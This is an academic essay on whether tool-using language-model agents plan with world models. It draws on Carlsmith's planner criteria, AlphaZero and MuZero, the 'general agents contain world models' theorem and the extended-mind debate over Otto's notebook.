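Turning a piece on the screen may also be faster than imagining it turned. Kirsh and Maglio put the physical turn at as little as 100 milliseconds and the mental one at 800 to 1,200. The mental estimate looks too high, because it comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two pieces matched, and the times include recognising the pieces and pressing a button. In the plotted results, answers took about 600 to 1,300 milliseconds for pieces up to 180 degrees apart, which suggests that a 90-degree turn added at most about 350 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio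 allow an extra 200 milliseconds in the physical turn for choosing the key, so it would save little time. Their other argument, that the physical turn spares the player from holding an image in memory, doesn't depend on these numbers.

They call a physical action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the player physically closer to a goal, and epistemic if its main function is to improve the player's thinking, by reducing the memory it takes, the number of steps or the chance of error. The clearest example of an epistemic action is a player running a piece to the wall and back before dropping it, apparently to check which column it is in. Players did this before about 1% of drops, mostly from high up, where the column is harder to judge. After the check, pieces fell 19 to 20 squares on average, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops.

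Calling a simulator is epistemic in this sense, or close to it, but so is using a calculator or saving a note. The run to the wall is epistemic too, and it takes place in the real game. The separation test differs from Kirsh and Maglio's distinction because it depends on where an action's effects occur rather than on the action's purpose. An agent that breaks into a live server just to see whether it can has an epistemic purpose, but its action still affects the real server.

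### A trial that the agent can undo

A player who moves a Tetris piece left and then back again leaves it in the same column, but may have learned something. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that a planner should not treat the situations before and after these moves as the same state. They propose that each state in a search should include both how the world is and what the player knows.

In the strip with the icy cell, an agent that has slid to cell 4 doesn't know whether the ice also affects something coming from the other side. It presses "left", and the ice returns it to cell 4. In Kirsh and Maglio's terms, it has gone from (cell 4, rule unknown) to (cell 4, rule known). A search that recorded only positions would never choose this move, because the agent's position is the same afterwards.

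The move still happened in the real game, so it fails the separation condition, and it used up a turn. In Tetris, the piece keeps falling while the player moves it. At medium speed it falls one square every 150 milliseconds, and players averaged about 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, so it drops around three squares while a player moves it away and back. In other environments, somebody may react before the agent reverses the action. If an agent deletes a shared folder and restores it a minute later, anyone who needed a file during that minute has lost time. The agent can also be wrong about whether it can undo the action.

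The difficult cases are those where an action can be completely undone. Many databases let a user make a change, see the result and cancel it before anybody else can see it. This seems to pass the separation test, because the change never reaches the data that other people rely on, and the trial works just as it would in a copy. A reasonable rule is to count a trial as a simulation if nothing in the target environment could have responded before the agent reversed the action.

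Kirsh and Maglio also give the example of a chess beginner who moves a piece to see what it would open up. Under this rule, the beginner is acting, not simulating, because the opponent has seen the move, even if they let the beginner put the piece back.

### Is every reference book a world model?

One could object that the tests are too broad. A physics textbook implies predictions about many states and actions, so an agent that consults one might seem to be consulting a world model.

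Consulting some reference works meets all four tests. A guide to drug interactions, for example, lists what happens when a patient who takes one drug adds another. When a doctor checks the guide before prescribing, the first drug is the state, adding the second is the action, and the entry gives the outcome. This doesn't undermine the tests, because a transition function can be a printed table. The one for the seven-cell strip needs at most 14 entries, one for each cell and direction.

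Few books are like this, because the table soon becomes too large. If each of the two blocks in m0r0 could stand on 100 cells, there would be 10,000 pairs of positions, and with four possible moves the table would need 40,000 entries. A program avoids this by computing each entry when the agent needs it.

Consulting a textbook is only a look-up, like reading the web page that warns about the ice, because the agent's network still has to apply the rule. But some search services now use a language model to write an answer. When an agent asks one of them what would happen if it took a certain action, the service makes the prediction, so that call consults a model.

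### Is a perfect copy a model?

The opposite objection is that the tests are wrong to count a cloned environment as a model. On this view, the clone is the same software with the same rules, so an agent that tries a move there is making the move somewhere else, and nothing in the clone represents anything.

Qian and colleagues used clones for tasks such as FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. An agent that falls in the clone is still safe in the real game and now knows which step to avoid, which is what a planner needs from a world model. A clone that gets one rule wrong is clearly a model of the game, and correcting that rule shouldn't stop it from being one.

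The objection has a point about understanding, because a clone returns outcomes without explaining them. If strategic awareness requires the agent itself to understand why power is useful, a clone alone doesn't provide that. Perfect copies are also available only for software that runs in isolation. Brooks complained that the planning tradition let researchers test ideas without real robots or sensor data, and he found that many problems of perception and action became serious only in a physical machine.

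Nothing in a program marks one instance as the copy and another as the original. If a company puts the agent's test container into service, that container becomes the target environment. A copy that can send real emails or reach the internet is also not separate from the real environment for any action that uses those connections, even if everyone calls it a simulation. An evaluator has to check what the copy was connected to in order to tell whether the agent was simulating or acting.

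## Must the model be inside the network to meet the definition?

A simulator or a cloned environment can work as a world model, but an agent that uses one gets its predictions from outside its neural network. Whether such an agent plans in Carlsmith's sense depends on what he requires of a planner. The only language model in the planning sections of his April 2021 report is GPT-3, which he describes as a system that predicts text. He doesn't discuss language models that call tools, so applying his definition to them is an inference, but he covers enough unusual cases to make it fairly safe.

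### What Carlsmith requires of a planner

Carlsmith starts from examples of human planning, such as organising and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. The person uses a model of which actions cause which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly on their criteria. Some people doubt that human minds work this way, but Carlsmith thinks this doesn't matter for his purposes, as long as people do something "close enough" to justify predicting their behaviour as if they did.

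He applies the same standard to AI systems and writes that he is "not imposing any specific constraints on the cognitive algorithms or forms of representation". A world model could therefore be a pattern of network weights, a printed table or a Python file.

The agent that played the puzzle game m0r0 meets this standard. If an observer knows a level's layout, and assumes that the agent knows it too and wants to reach the goal, the observer will predict that the agent takes a valid route. That prediction will be right whether the network or a Python interpreter traced the route. It might fail if somebody switched off the interpreter. But Carlsmith says he isn't assuming that a planner plans in all circumstances, so an agent that plans only while it has its tools could still count as a planner.

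For Carlsmith, predictable behaviour is not enough, and what produces it also matters. An observer can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, yet he excludes thermostats, along with forest fires and balls rolling downhill, because nothing in them is close enough to planning with a model. He is undecided about AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out flexible strategies over long periods, but he can't tell whether it represents their long-term consequences. The m0r0 agent is an easier case than AlphaStar because its model and its search were programs that anyone could open and read.

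Carlsmith also says he is not assuming that "agentic planners cannot be constituted by many interacting, non-agentic-planning systems", which leaves open whether they can be. He is more definite about advanced capability, which he says a collection of smaller interacting systems can have. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 produced text, an interpreter executed code and a search tried moves in order. Even if none of these parts planned by itself, the whole could still have planned.

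Carlsmith excludes some systems that write plans, but the reason is the plan's purpose, not the model's location. If someone gives a system like GPT-3 the line "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:", it may write a good plan, but Carlsmith says it doesn't qualify, because it isn't writing the plan in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a classical planner solves a problem and a network translates the solution into English. If the system only gives the user that description, it seems to be a plan generator, even though its rules are correct and its search is reliable. The m0r0 agent, by contrast, made the moves it had planned and revised its program when the game changed. Its objective came from a prompt, but Carlsmith allows that something can be a planner once somebody gives it a task.

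### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

Carlsmith's examples of planners include DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. All three choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which Hao and colleagues later used with a language model. The programs differ in where the search gets its predictions.

AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network, (p, v) = f(s), takes a position s and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The search runs in the same kind of rounds as Hao and colleagues' method, but ordinary code containing the rules of the game works out the position after each move. When the search reaches a position it has not evaluated yet, the network returns p and v for it, and the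 search includes v in the running average for each move on the path.

After many rounds, AlphaZero chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each option. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the network's probabilities as a bonus that steers the search towards promising moves. The network does this well enough that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

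However, the network does not output the next position. If engineers built such a program for the strip with the icy cell, the network might receive cell 2 and return a 90% probability for "right" and a good chance of winning. The rules code would compute that moving right leads to cell 4, so it is the part that takes a state and an action and returns what follows.

AlphaGo worked in a similar way, using one network to estimate move probabilities and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo also judged positions by playing simulated games to the end with a faster, cruder way of choosing moves. Engineers supplied the rules here too. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the AlphaGo programs' dependence on a perfect model or precise rules as a limitation.

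The rules code is only part of each program's world model. It predicts the board after a move in Go, but it can't predict the opponent's reply, only which replies are legal. The search predicts the reply by choosing moves for both players with the help of the networks, so this part of the world model depends on the networks even though the rules code is outside them.

MuZero receives no rules for use in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that DeepMind trained together:

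- A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero's search calls the dynamics function where AlphaZero's search would run the rules. The functions are trained only to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search will prefer, so the hidden states don't have to match real positions. On the strip, the dynamics function would turn the numbers for cell 2 and the action "right" into other numbers, and an engineer might not be able to read "cell 4" from them. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

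| System | What predicts the next state | What evaluates it | What chooses the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules written as code | A network and simulated games | Tree search |
| AlphaZero | Rules written as code | The network | Tree search |
| MuZero | The network | The network | Tree search |
| The m0r0 agent | A program that GPT-5.5 wrote | A check for the goal | Breadth-first search |

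Carlsmith counts the first three rows as planners without remarking on the difference, so he can't be requiring that the model be inside a network. None of the four systems does all of its planning inside a network. MuZero's network contains the model, but ordinary software runs the search. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well with only one simulation per move, which amounts to choosing moves from the network's output alone. They suggest that the trained network had already learned much of what searching would add.

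Stockfish, which Carlsmith doesn't mention, is a more extreme case. The version that AlphaZero played had no neural network. It evaluated positions with features that people had designed and searched using rules written as code. It still predicted the results of moves and picked the one that led to the best outcome it could find. A rule that only networks can hold world models would mean that this version of Stockfish didn't plan.

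Self-driving cars, which Carlsmith also counts as planners, may be another example. He understands them to combine long-range route planning, like that of Google Maps, with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, though he says he hasn't investigated this. A route planner of that kind works from a stored map.

### The best case for requiring a model in the network

Someone who thinks the network must contain the model can accept all of this and still reject the comparison with language agents. DeepMind built AlphaZero's rules, search and network as parts of one program. The network learned from games that the search played, and the name "AlphaZero" refers to the whole program. By contrast, a company trains a language model once and then puts it into thousands of products, whose tools change from week to week. AlphaGo and AlphaZero show that a system's world model can be outside its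 network, but they don't show that a simulator counts as a system's own when the system merely has access to it.

Risk is another reason to distinguish agents with an internal world model from agents that rely on an outside simulator. Carlsmith wants his definition to pick out systems whose behaviour could depend on the usefulness of power. A network with its own world model keeps that model in every product that uses it, including untested ones, whereas a network that needs an outside simulator can't plan once somebody disconnects the simulator. A definition that treats both agents as planners hides this difference in risk.

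This is a good argument for recording where the model is, but it doesn't show that only the network counts. An agent can plan even if somebody could easily stop it from planning. A traveller who needs a timetable to plan a journey still plans it when a timetable is available. Carlsmith's own examples of planning include a traveller to New York who double-checks when the flight leaves, and the design of a component for a particle collider, which engineers would normally do with simulation software.

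His wording doesn't require ownership either. Planners act "on the basis of" models, and strategic awareness concerns the models that a system "uses". He does write of a system "possessing" models when he explains strategic awareness, but he introduces that passage as a loose description. That one word is weak evidence for an ownership rule, which he never states and which his examples contradict.

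The point about borrowed simulators is stronger. Carlsmith's text leaves unclear whether a simulator belongs to the system if it is neither part of the agent's program nor made by the agent. The m0r0 agent is closer to AlphaZero here, because it wrote its program for that game and planned with it.

### A theorem about capable agents

Another reason the network might have to contain a world model is that no agent could succeed at many different tasks without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025), whose conference version is titled *General agents need world models*. They asked whether an agent could become generally capable without learning how its environment works, as Brooks had hoped. Their theorem rests on four assumptions.

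- **Environment.** There is a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state.
- **Goals.** A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
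- **Agent.** The agent is a function that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The same inputs always give the same action. Researchers call this function the agent's policy.
- **Competence.** For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the chance that the best possible agent would have. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

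One example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

Given these assumptions, anyone who can observe what the agent does for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a). Writing P for the true probability, the error is limited by

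|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5, the goal depth n is 51 and the failure rate δ is 0.1. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The square root of 0.5/45 is about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between 0.395 and 0.605.

The bound tightens with depth. With n = 501 and the same failure rate, the error is at most 0.033. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which might do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, has an error of at most 0.1 at that depth. Doing even moderately well at very long tasks therefore requires an accurate model.

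The error bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.021, or about twice the probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### How choices reveal the model

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the ice on the strip is patchy, so that a player who moves right from cell 2 slides to cell 4 half the time and otherwise stops on cell 3. An evaluator wants to learn this probability from an agent on cell 1 without looking inside it. Call each press of "right" on cell 2 an attempt. The evaluator picks a number k and gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

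- press "right" first, then slide at most k times in 25 attempts; or
- press "left" first, then slide more than k times in 25 attempts.

The agent has no time limit and can always get back to cell 2, so its opening move doesn't affect its chances on either bet and only shows which bet it has taken. The goal has depth 51, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each attempt (press "right" on cell 2, then land where the sequence requires).

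The evaluator asks about each k from 0 to 25. With k = 0, the agent should press "left", because 25 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one slide. With k = 25, it should press "right", because 25 attempts can't produce more than 25 slides. The agent switches from "left" to "right" somewhere in between.

For k = 11, the chance of at most 11 slides is about 34.5%, and the chance of more than 11 is about 65.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 90% of the better bet's, so here it has to press "left". For k = 13 the odds are reversed, and it has to press "right". At k = 12 the bets are equal, and it may press either. The agent therefore first presses "right" at k = 12 or 13, and dividing that k by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. Either estimate is off by 0.02, much less than the limit of 0.105, which also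 has to hold in less favourable cases.

By repeating this for every cell, move and possible next cell, the evaluator recovers the whole transition function without ever asking the agent about ice. The agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal of depth n, because the proof uses only a small set of bets like these.

The method can't recover transition probabilities from an agent that looks only one step ahead. If the goal is to be on cell 4 at the next step, an agent on cell 2 should press "right" whether the chance of sliding is 5% or 95%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such immediate goals.

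Richens and colleagues distinguish their result from the older "good regulator" theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, under which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They object that the "model" in that theorem is just the regulator's policy, which could take the same action in every state, so a heater that is always on could count as a model.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the competence assumption. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The test used only one very small environment, so it is little evidence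 of how well the method would work on an agent that uses a computer.

### What the theorem counts as the agent

The proof uses only the agent's choices. It treats the agent as a function from histories and goals to actions, regardless of how the agent computes that function. The theorem therefore applies to any architecture, but it can't show where the world model is in an agent with several parts.

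A tool-using agent receives a history and a goal. The network writes some code, the scaffold runs it, the network reads the output, and eventually the agent makes a move in the target environment. This whole process is the function that maps histories and goals to moves. So if the agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply, the theorem implies that the composite system contains a world model, but not that the network alone does.

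Suppose an agent on the patchy strip uses its network only to translate goals from English into a formal language. A planning program then works out the better bet from a file that gives the chance of sliding as 0.5. This agent meets the theorem's assumptions with a failure rate of 0, and an evaluator who offered it the bets would recover a value close to 0.5. If the ice melted a little and an engineer changed the file to 0.2, the evaluator would recover a value close to 0.2, although the network had not changed.

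Richens and colleagues write that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, the numbers that a network computes while it runs, because "the policy is a function of those activations". This is right when the network alone decides the action, but a tool-using agent's actions also depend on programs and files outside the network. The tool's output affects the network's activations when the network reads it, but that output might be only an instruction such as "press right" rather than a world model.

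The theorem can also apply to the network alone, if an evaluator treats everything else, including the Python interpreter, as part of the environment. Each tool call is then an action. But the bets depend on the agent's first action after it receives the goal, so the network has to choose before any simulation has run. A network that relies on a simulator would choose badly and fail the competence assumption, so the theorem would not apply to it. If the network still chose well, it would have to contain the model itself. The evaluator has to decide what to count as the agent before using the theorem, and the result can differ between the network and the composite system.

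Carlsmith's condition and the theorem also cover different things. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a world model, but they note that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan, which Carlsmith requires. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as a planner, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because AlphaZero pursues a single objective instead of accepting many goals. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and a chess player can't return to the opening position once a piece has been captured. Many actions outside games can't be undone either, so this assumption is substantial.

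### Extensions and limits since 2025

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, and agents seldom see the full state of their environment. The original theorem covers neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both, but with a weaker bound and only for δ below one half. In the example with P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the new bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105. δ must be below one half because the proof uses two-way bets. An agent that picks between them by tossing a coin always has at least half the success rate of the best possible agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

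Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The goal "slide at most 12 times in 25 attempts" can be met by any of about 16.8 million different sequences of slides and stops. In his version, for agents that don't act at random, the agent chooses between just two sequences, such as sliding on each of r attempts or stopping on each of s attempts. Its choice shows which of P^r and (1 − P)^s is larger, and varying r and s narrows down P. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n (more exactly, log n/n), faster than in the original theorem.

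He finds it somewhat counterintuitive that an optimal agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even when every state looks identical to it. He explains that these goals have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. He suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be fast, and that it doesn't hold for goals that concern only what the agent can observe. A model extracted this way could therefore be accurate and still have little to do with how the agent gets around.

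The competence assumption can also be weakened. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires competence only on average over a chosen set of goals, instead of on every goal, and it allows agents that act at random. The recovered model predicts what follows an action, but in general it can't be used to tell which of two simultaneous changes in the environment caused the other.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a limit in the opposite direction. If an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, a second model of the environment can explain its behaviour equally well, so observing the policy isn't enough to identify the true one. For example, an agent that only tries to reach cell 6 will keep pressing "right" however slippery the ice is. The paper argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical steps, and it provides guarantees for those steps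 alone. If this also describes language agents, which seems likely, an evaluator could recover some parts of their world models from their choices but not others.

The original theorem also concerns an agent that is already competent, whereas the m0r0 agent knew nothing about the game at the start and learned the rules by playing. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses agents that have to work out their situation from experience. It argues that earlier theorems give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment and recover the world model by varying that label. Without the label, any information about the world has to be in the agent's memory of what has happened so far. In an agent like the one Fox and colleagues built, much of that memory is a log file that the scaffold keeps outside the network.

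## Is an outside simulator part of the agent or something it uses?

Two evaluators can disagree about whether the same product has a world model if one counts only the network as the agent and the other also counts its tools. Philosophers have had a similar argument about people since the 1990s, over whether a notebook or calculator that someone thinks with is part of their mind or something their mind uses.

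### A model "within its head"

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, treated prediction as one of the most basic abilities thought provides. Prediction lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building it and waiting to see whether it collapses. In a passage that Williams (2017) quotes, Craik supposes that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions "within its head", and can therefore react to situations before they arise.

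Taken literally, the words "within its head" exclude a Python program outside the network. But one of Craik's own examples of a model was a machine, Kelvin's tide predictor. Extracts from his book on the website Farnam Street describe it as a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations to reproduce the changing water level at a given place. It looked nothing like a tide, but Craik counted it as a model because it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered. A simulator meets that standard too. "Within its head" describes where an organism keeps its model, but something doesn't have to be in a head to be a model.

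Daniel Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* (1996) distinguishes creatures by how they test their actions. Popperian creatures (after Karl Popper) try out actions in an inner model and discard the bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures (after Richard Gregory) also have an inner model, which they improve with thinking tools borrowed from their culture, above all words. An agent that gets every prediction from a simulator fits neither description, because it has no inner model.

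### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare three ways of judging whether a shape on a screen would fit a slot. One person turns the shape in their imagination. Another presses a button that turns it on the screen. A third, in the future, uses a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be thinking, just as imagining is, and the button does the same computation as the implant. The only remaining difference is that the button's computation happens outside the skull, and the dispute is over whether that matters.

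Their general claim, usually called the parity principle, is that if part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Applied to m0r0, this favours treating the composite system as the agent. If GPT-5.5's network had traced the 50-move route in its own activations, we would call that part of the agent's reasoning. The Python interpreter traced the same route, so by the parity principle its work is also part of the agent's reasoning.

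Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga remembers the address. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto. They also imagine a twin whose body is identical to Otto's but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. He walks to the wrong street, so the two men's beliefs differ although their brains don't. The agent that read the chance of sliding on ice from a file is similar, since editing the file changes its choices but not its network.

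The comparison with Inga works because Otto's notebook has certain features:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth feature as debatable, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

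In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that a real mind is portable, a core set of abilities that a person can bring to any situation. They answer that reliability matters more than location. A calculator that is always there when someone needs it is reliable enough, and brains also lose abilities temporarily during sleep or drunkenness.

### Three objections

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a process with being part of it. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for example, aren't part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa also argue that to show a notebook is part of a mind, one would first need an account of what makes a process cognitive.

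In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) argue that cognitive states must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would. Nobody can assign a meaning to a group of neurons this way, partly because nobody can pick out the right group. Engineers are in much the same position with a trained network, whereas the variables in a Python program mean what its author intended. If we extend the test to AI, MuZero's learned model might pass, while the m0r0 program would fail. But the test doesn't measure whether either model predicts well or whether the agent acts on its predictions. Adams and Aizawa also limit their claim to how things are now and allow that cognition outside the skull is possible.

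Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people depend heavily on their surroundings, but sees this as evidence for what he calls embedded cognition, in which a mind inside the body makes clever use of things outside it. Needing to know about B to understand A doesn't make B part of A. A historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Dennett gives the example of elderly people who can look after themselves at home but not in an institution, because their homes are full of familiar reminders. He concludes that moving them separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert thinks it is enough to say that their minds rely on the reminders.

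Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, adds a positive account. A mind is a lasting set of mechanisms that work together, in overlapping groups, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. He proposes a way to identify them:

1. Form every group of two or more mechanisms that have contributed to the subject's intelligent behaviour.
2. For each kind of behaviour, work out how likely some members of a group are to contribute, given that the rest do.
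3. Keep the probabilities above a natural gap between high and low values.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears among those that remain. The mechanisms above a clear gap in the counts make up the mind.

Suppose an agent does 21 kinds of task. When it plays the game m0r0, the network, the Python interpreter and a program that simulates the game always contribute. In the other 20 tasks, only the network and the interpreter do. For m0r0, the three mechanisms form three pairs and one group of three, which give 12 probabilities, all equal to 1, and each mechanism appears in 10 of them. Each of the other tasks gives two high probabilities, both for the pair of network and interpreter. Across all 21 tasks, the network and the interpreter each appear in 50 high probabilities, and the game program appears in 10. The account therefore counts the interpreter as part of the agent and the game program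 as a temporary aid. This example only illustrates the method, since a real application would need more than three mechanisms.

The measure doesn't depend on location, so a simulator that the agent used in nearly every task would also count as part of it. Rupert expects such cases to be rare among people, and he prefers the simpler theory that the only system is the one inside the body. His evidence is that psychologists find stable patterns in people's behaviour even when the materials around them change. AI agents are less stable, since the networks in the *Schema* comparison won few or no games in one scaffold and nearly all in another.

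Sterelny (2010), in *Minds*, treats outside aids as scaffolding, by which he means any support for thinking, not just the software around a network. People shape their surroundings to make thinking easier, much as beavers build dams to make living easier, and he regards cases like Otto's as extreme examples of this habit. According to a reader's notes on jzhao.xyz, *Extended view of the mind*, he ranks aids by criteria that include how far people can trust them and how closely the aid and its user have become fitted to each other. Otto's rivals could steal his notebook or add false entries, so a sensible Otto wouldn't risk much on the notebook alone. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, replies that some genuine cases of extended minds fail Sterelny's criteria, and uses unfamiliar tools as an example. Unfamiliar tools matter for AI agents because they often start a task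 with a simulator they haven't used before.

### Four tools, scored

The table scores four ways an agent might get a prediction from outside its network against Clark and Chalmers' first three conditions. The scores are judgements based on how such agents typically work.

| Tool | Constant and normally consulted | Easy to use | Automatically trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator the agent writes and keeps | Yes, during the task | Yes | Partly |
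| Simulator the developer supplies | Available, but often ignored | Yes | Often not |
| Web search | Available, used for some questions | Usually | No |
| Paid outside service | Only while somebody pays and the service runs | Yes, but each call costs money | Usually |

The simulator that the agent writes for itself comes closest to Otto's notebook. It even loosely meets the fourth condition, since the program is there because the agent wrote and accepted it. But it falls short on trust, because in the better designs the scaffold keeps checking the program against the game, while Otto doesn't check his notebook against a map before setting off. The checks make the agent more reliable, but under these conditions they also make the simulator less clearly part of it.

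Whether a supplied simulator meets the conditions depends on the rest of the agent. Some agents in Qian and colleagues' tests hardly ever ran their simulator, so for them it was more like a reference book on a shelf. If the scaffold ran the same simulator before every move and blocked any move with a bad predicted outcome, the simulator would meet the first and third conditions without any change to its own code.

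Web search is the least likely to count as part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was likely to fail several of their criteria for being part of someone's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Today's agents could be reliant and skilled enough, but an agent that automatically trusted every page would be easy to manipulate, so its developers have good reason to prevent such trust.

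The paid service is the hardest to score. A charge for each call encourages the agent to ration its use, which weakens the first condition. But payment doesn't rule a service out, because Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs might be partly in their accountant or in a waiter who remembers their favourite meals. The network is also often a paid outside service, since many agents run their scaffold on the user's computer and send each request to a network on a company's servers. If distance or payment put a tool outside the agent, they would put the network outside it too.

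The conditions also don't settle how long something must be available to count as "constant". Otto has kept his notebook for much of his life, but the m0r0 agent may last only as long as the game. The simulator it wrote was available for most of that agent's existence but almost none of GPT-5.5's, and other people were using GPT-5.5 for other things at the same time. Clark and Chalmers expect indeterminate cases like these and think the answer may depend on which standards matter in context.

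### What recent writers say about language agents

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as the language model plus its harness, or scaffold. The harness calls "external tools", so on this definition the scaffold is part of the agent and a separate simulator isn't. The definition is a convenient convention for a textbook, and doesn't by itself answer the philosophical question.

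In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) cite Clark and Chalmers but don't adopt their stronger claims about what minds are. They treat the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. They argue that outside aids often change the task instead of strengthening an ability. A shopping list replaces recalling each item with the easier task of recognising it, without improving anybody's memory. A simulator similarly changes a network's task, so the network only has to describe the rules and read the outcome.

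Otto's case starts with a person whose mind might extend into a notebook. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. If they are right, there may be no mind at the centre of the composite system to extend, so Otto's case may not apply directly. The composite system does better on this point, since its log and programs change as a result of what it does. But it still gets its goals from other people, which is another of their reasons for denying that a language model is autonomous.

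### Does fast access make a tool part of the agent?

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a measurable version of the first two conditions. They study memory stores, databases where an agent saves facts and looks them up later. A store that runs in the same process as the agent answers in about 100 microseconds, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times longer. They argue that the in-process store is fast enough to count as part of the agent's working memory, as long as the agent consults it, and that the networked store is normally a tool.

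They calculate how many lookups an agent can afford in each step of reasoning:

f = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

Here β is the largest share of total time that memory may take, r is the time the network spends reasoning in each step, and c is the time one lookup takes. Suppose β is 0.1 and r is one second. A lookup in the fast store takes 0.1166 milliseconds, including preparing the query on the same machine, so the agent can make about 953 lookups per step within this limit. With a remote store and a remote service to prepare the query, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds, and f, the maximum number of lookups per step, drops to 0.36, so the agent can't make even one in each step.

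Khan and Lipizzi tested an agent that could check a store before each action to see whether it had already done the same thing. They fixed the total time available for lookups and changed only the store's speed. With the fast store, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. With 15 milliseconds of added delay, it repeated about 1.5 on average, and with 110 milliseconds it repeated 7.2. This shows that speed affects behaviour under a time limit, but not that the fast store was part of the agent. At 110 milliseconds the agent had no time for any lookups, so the comparison was effectively between an agent with a store and one without.

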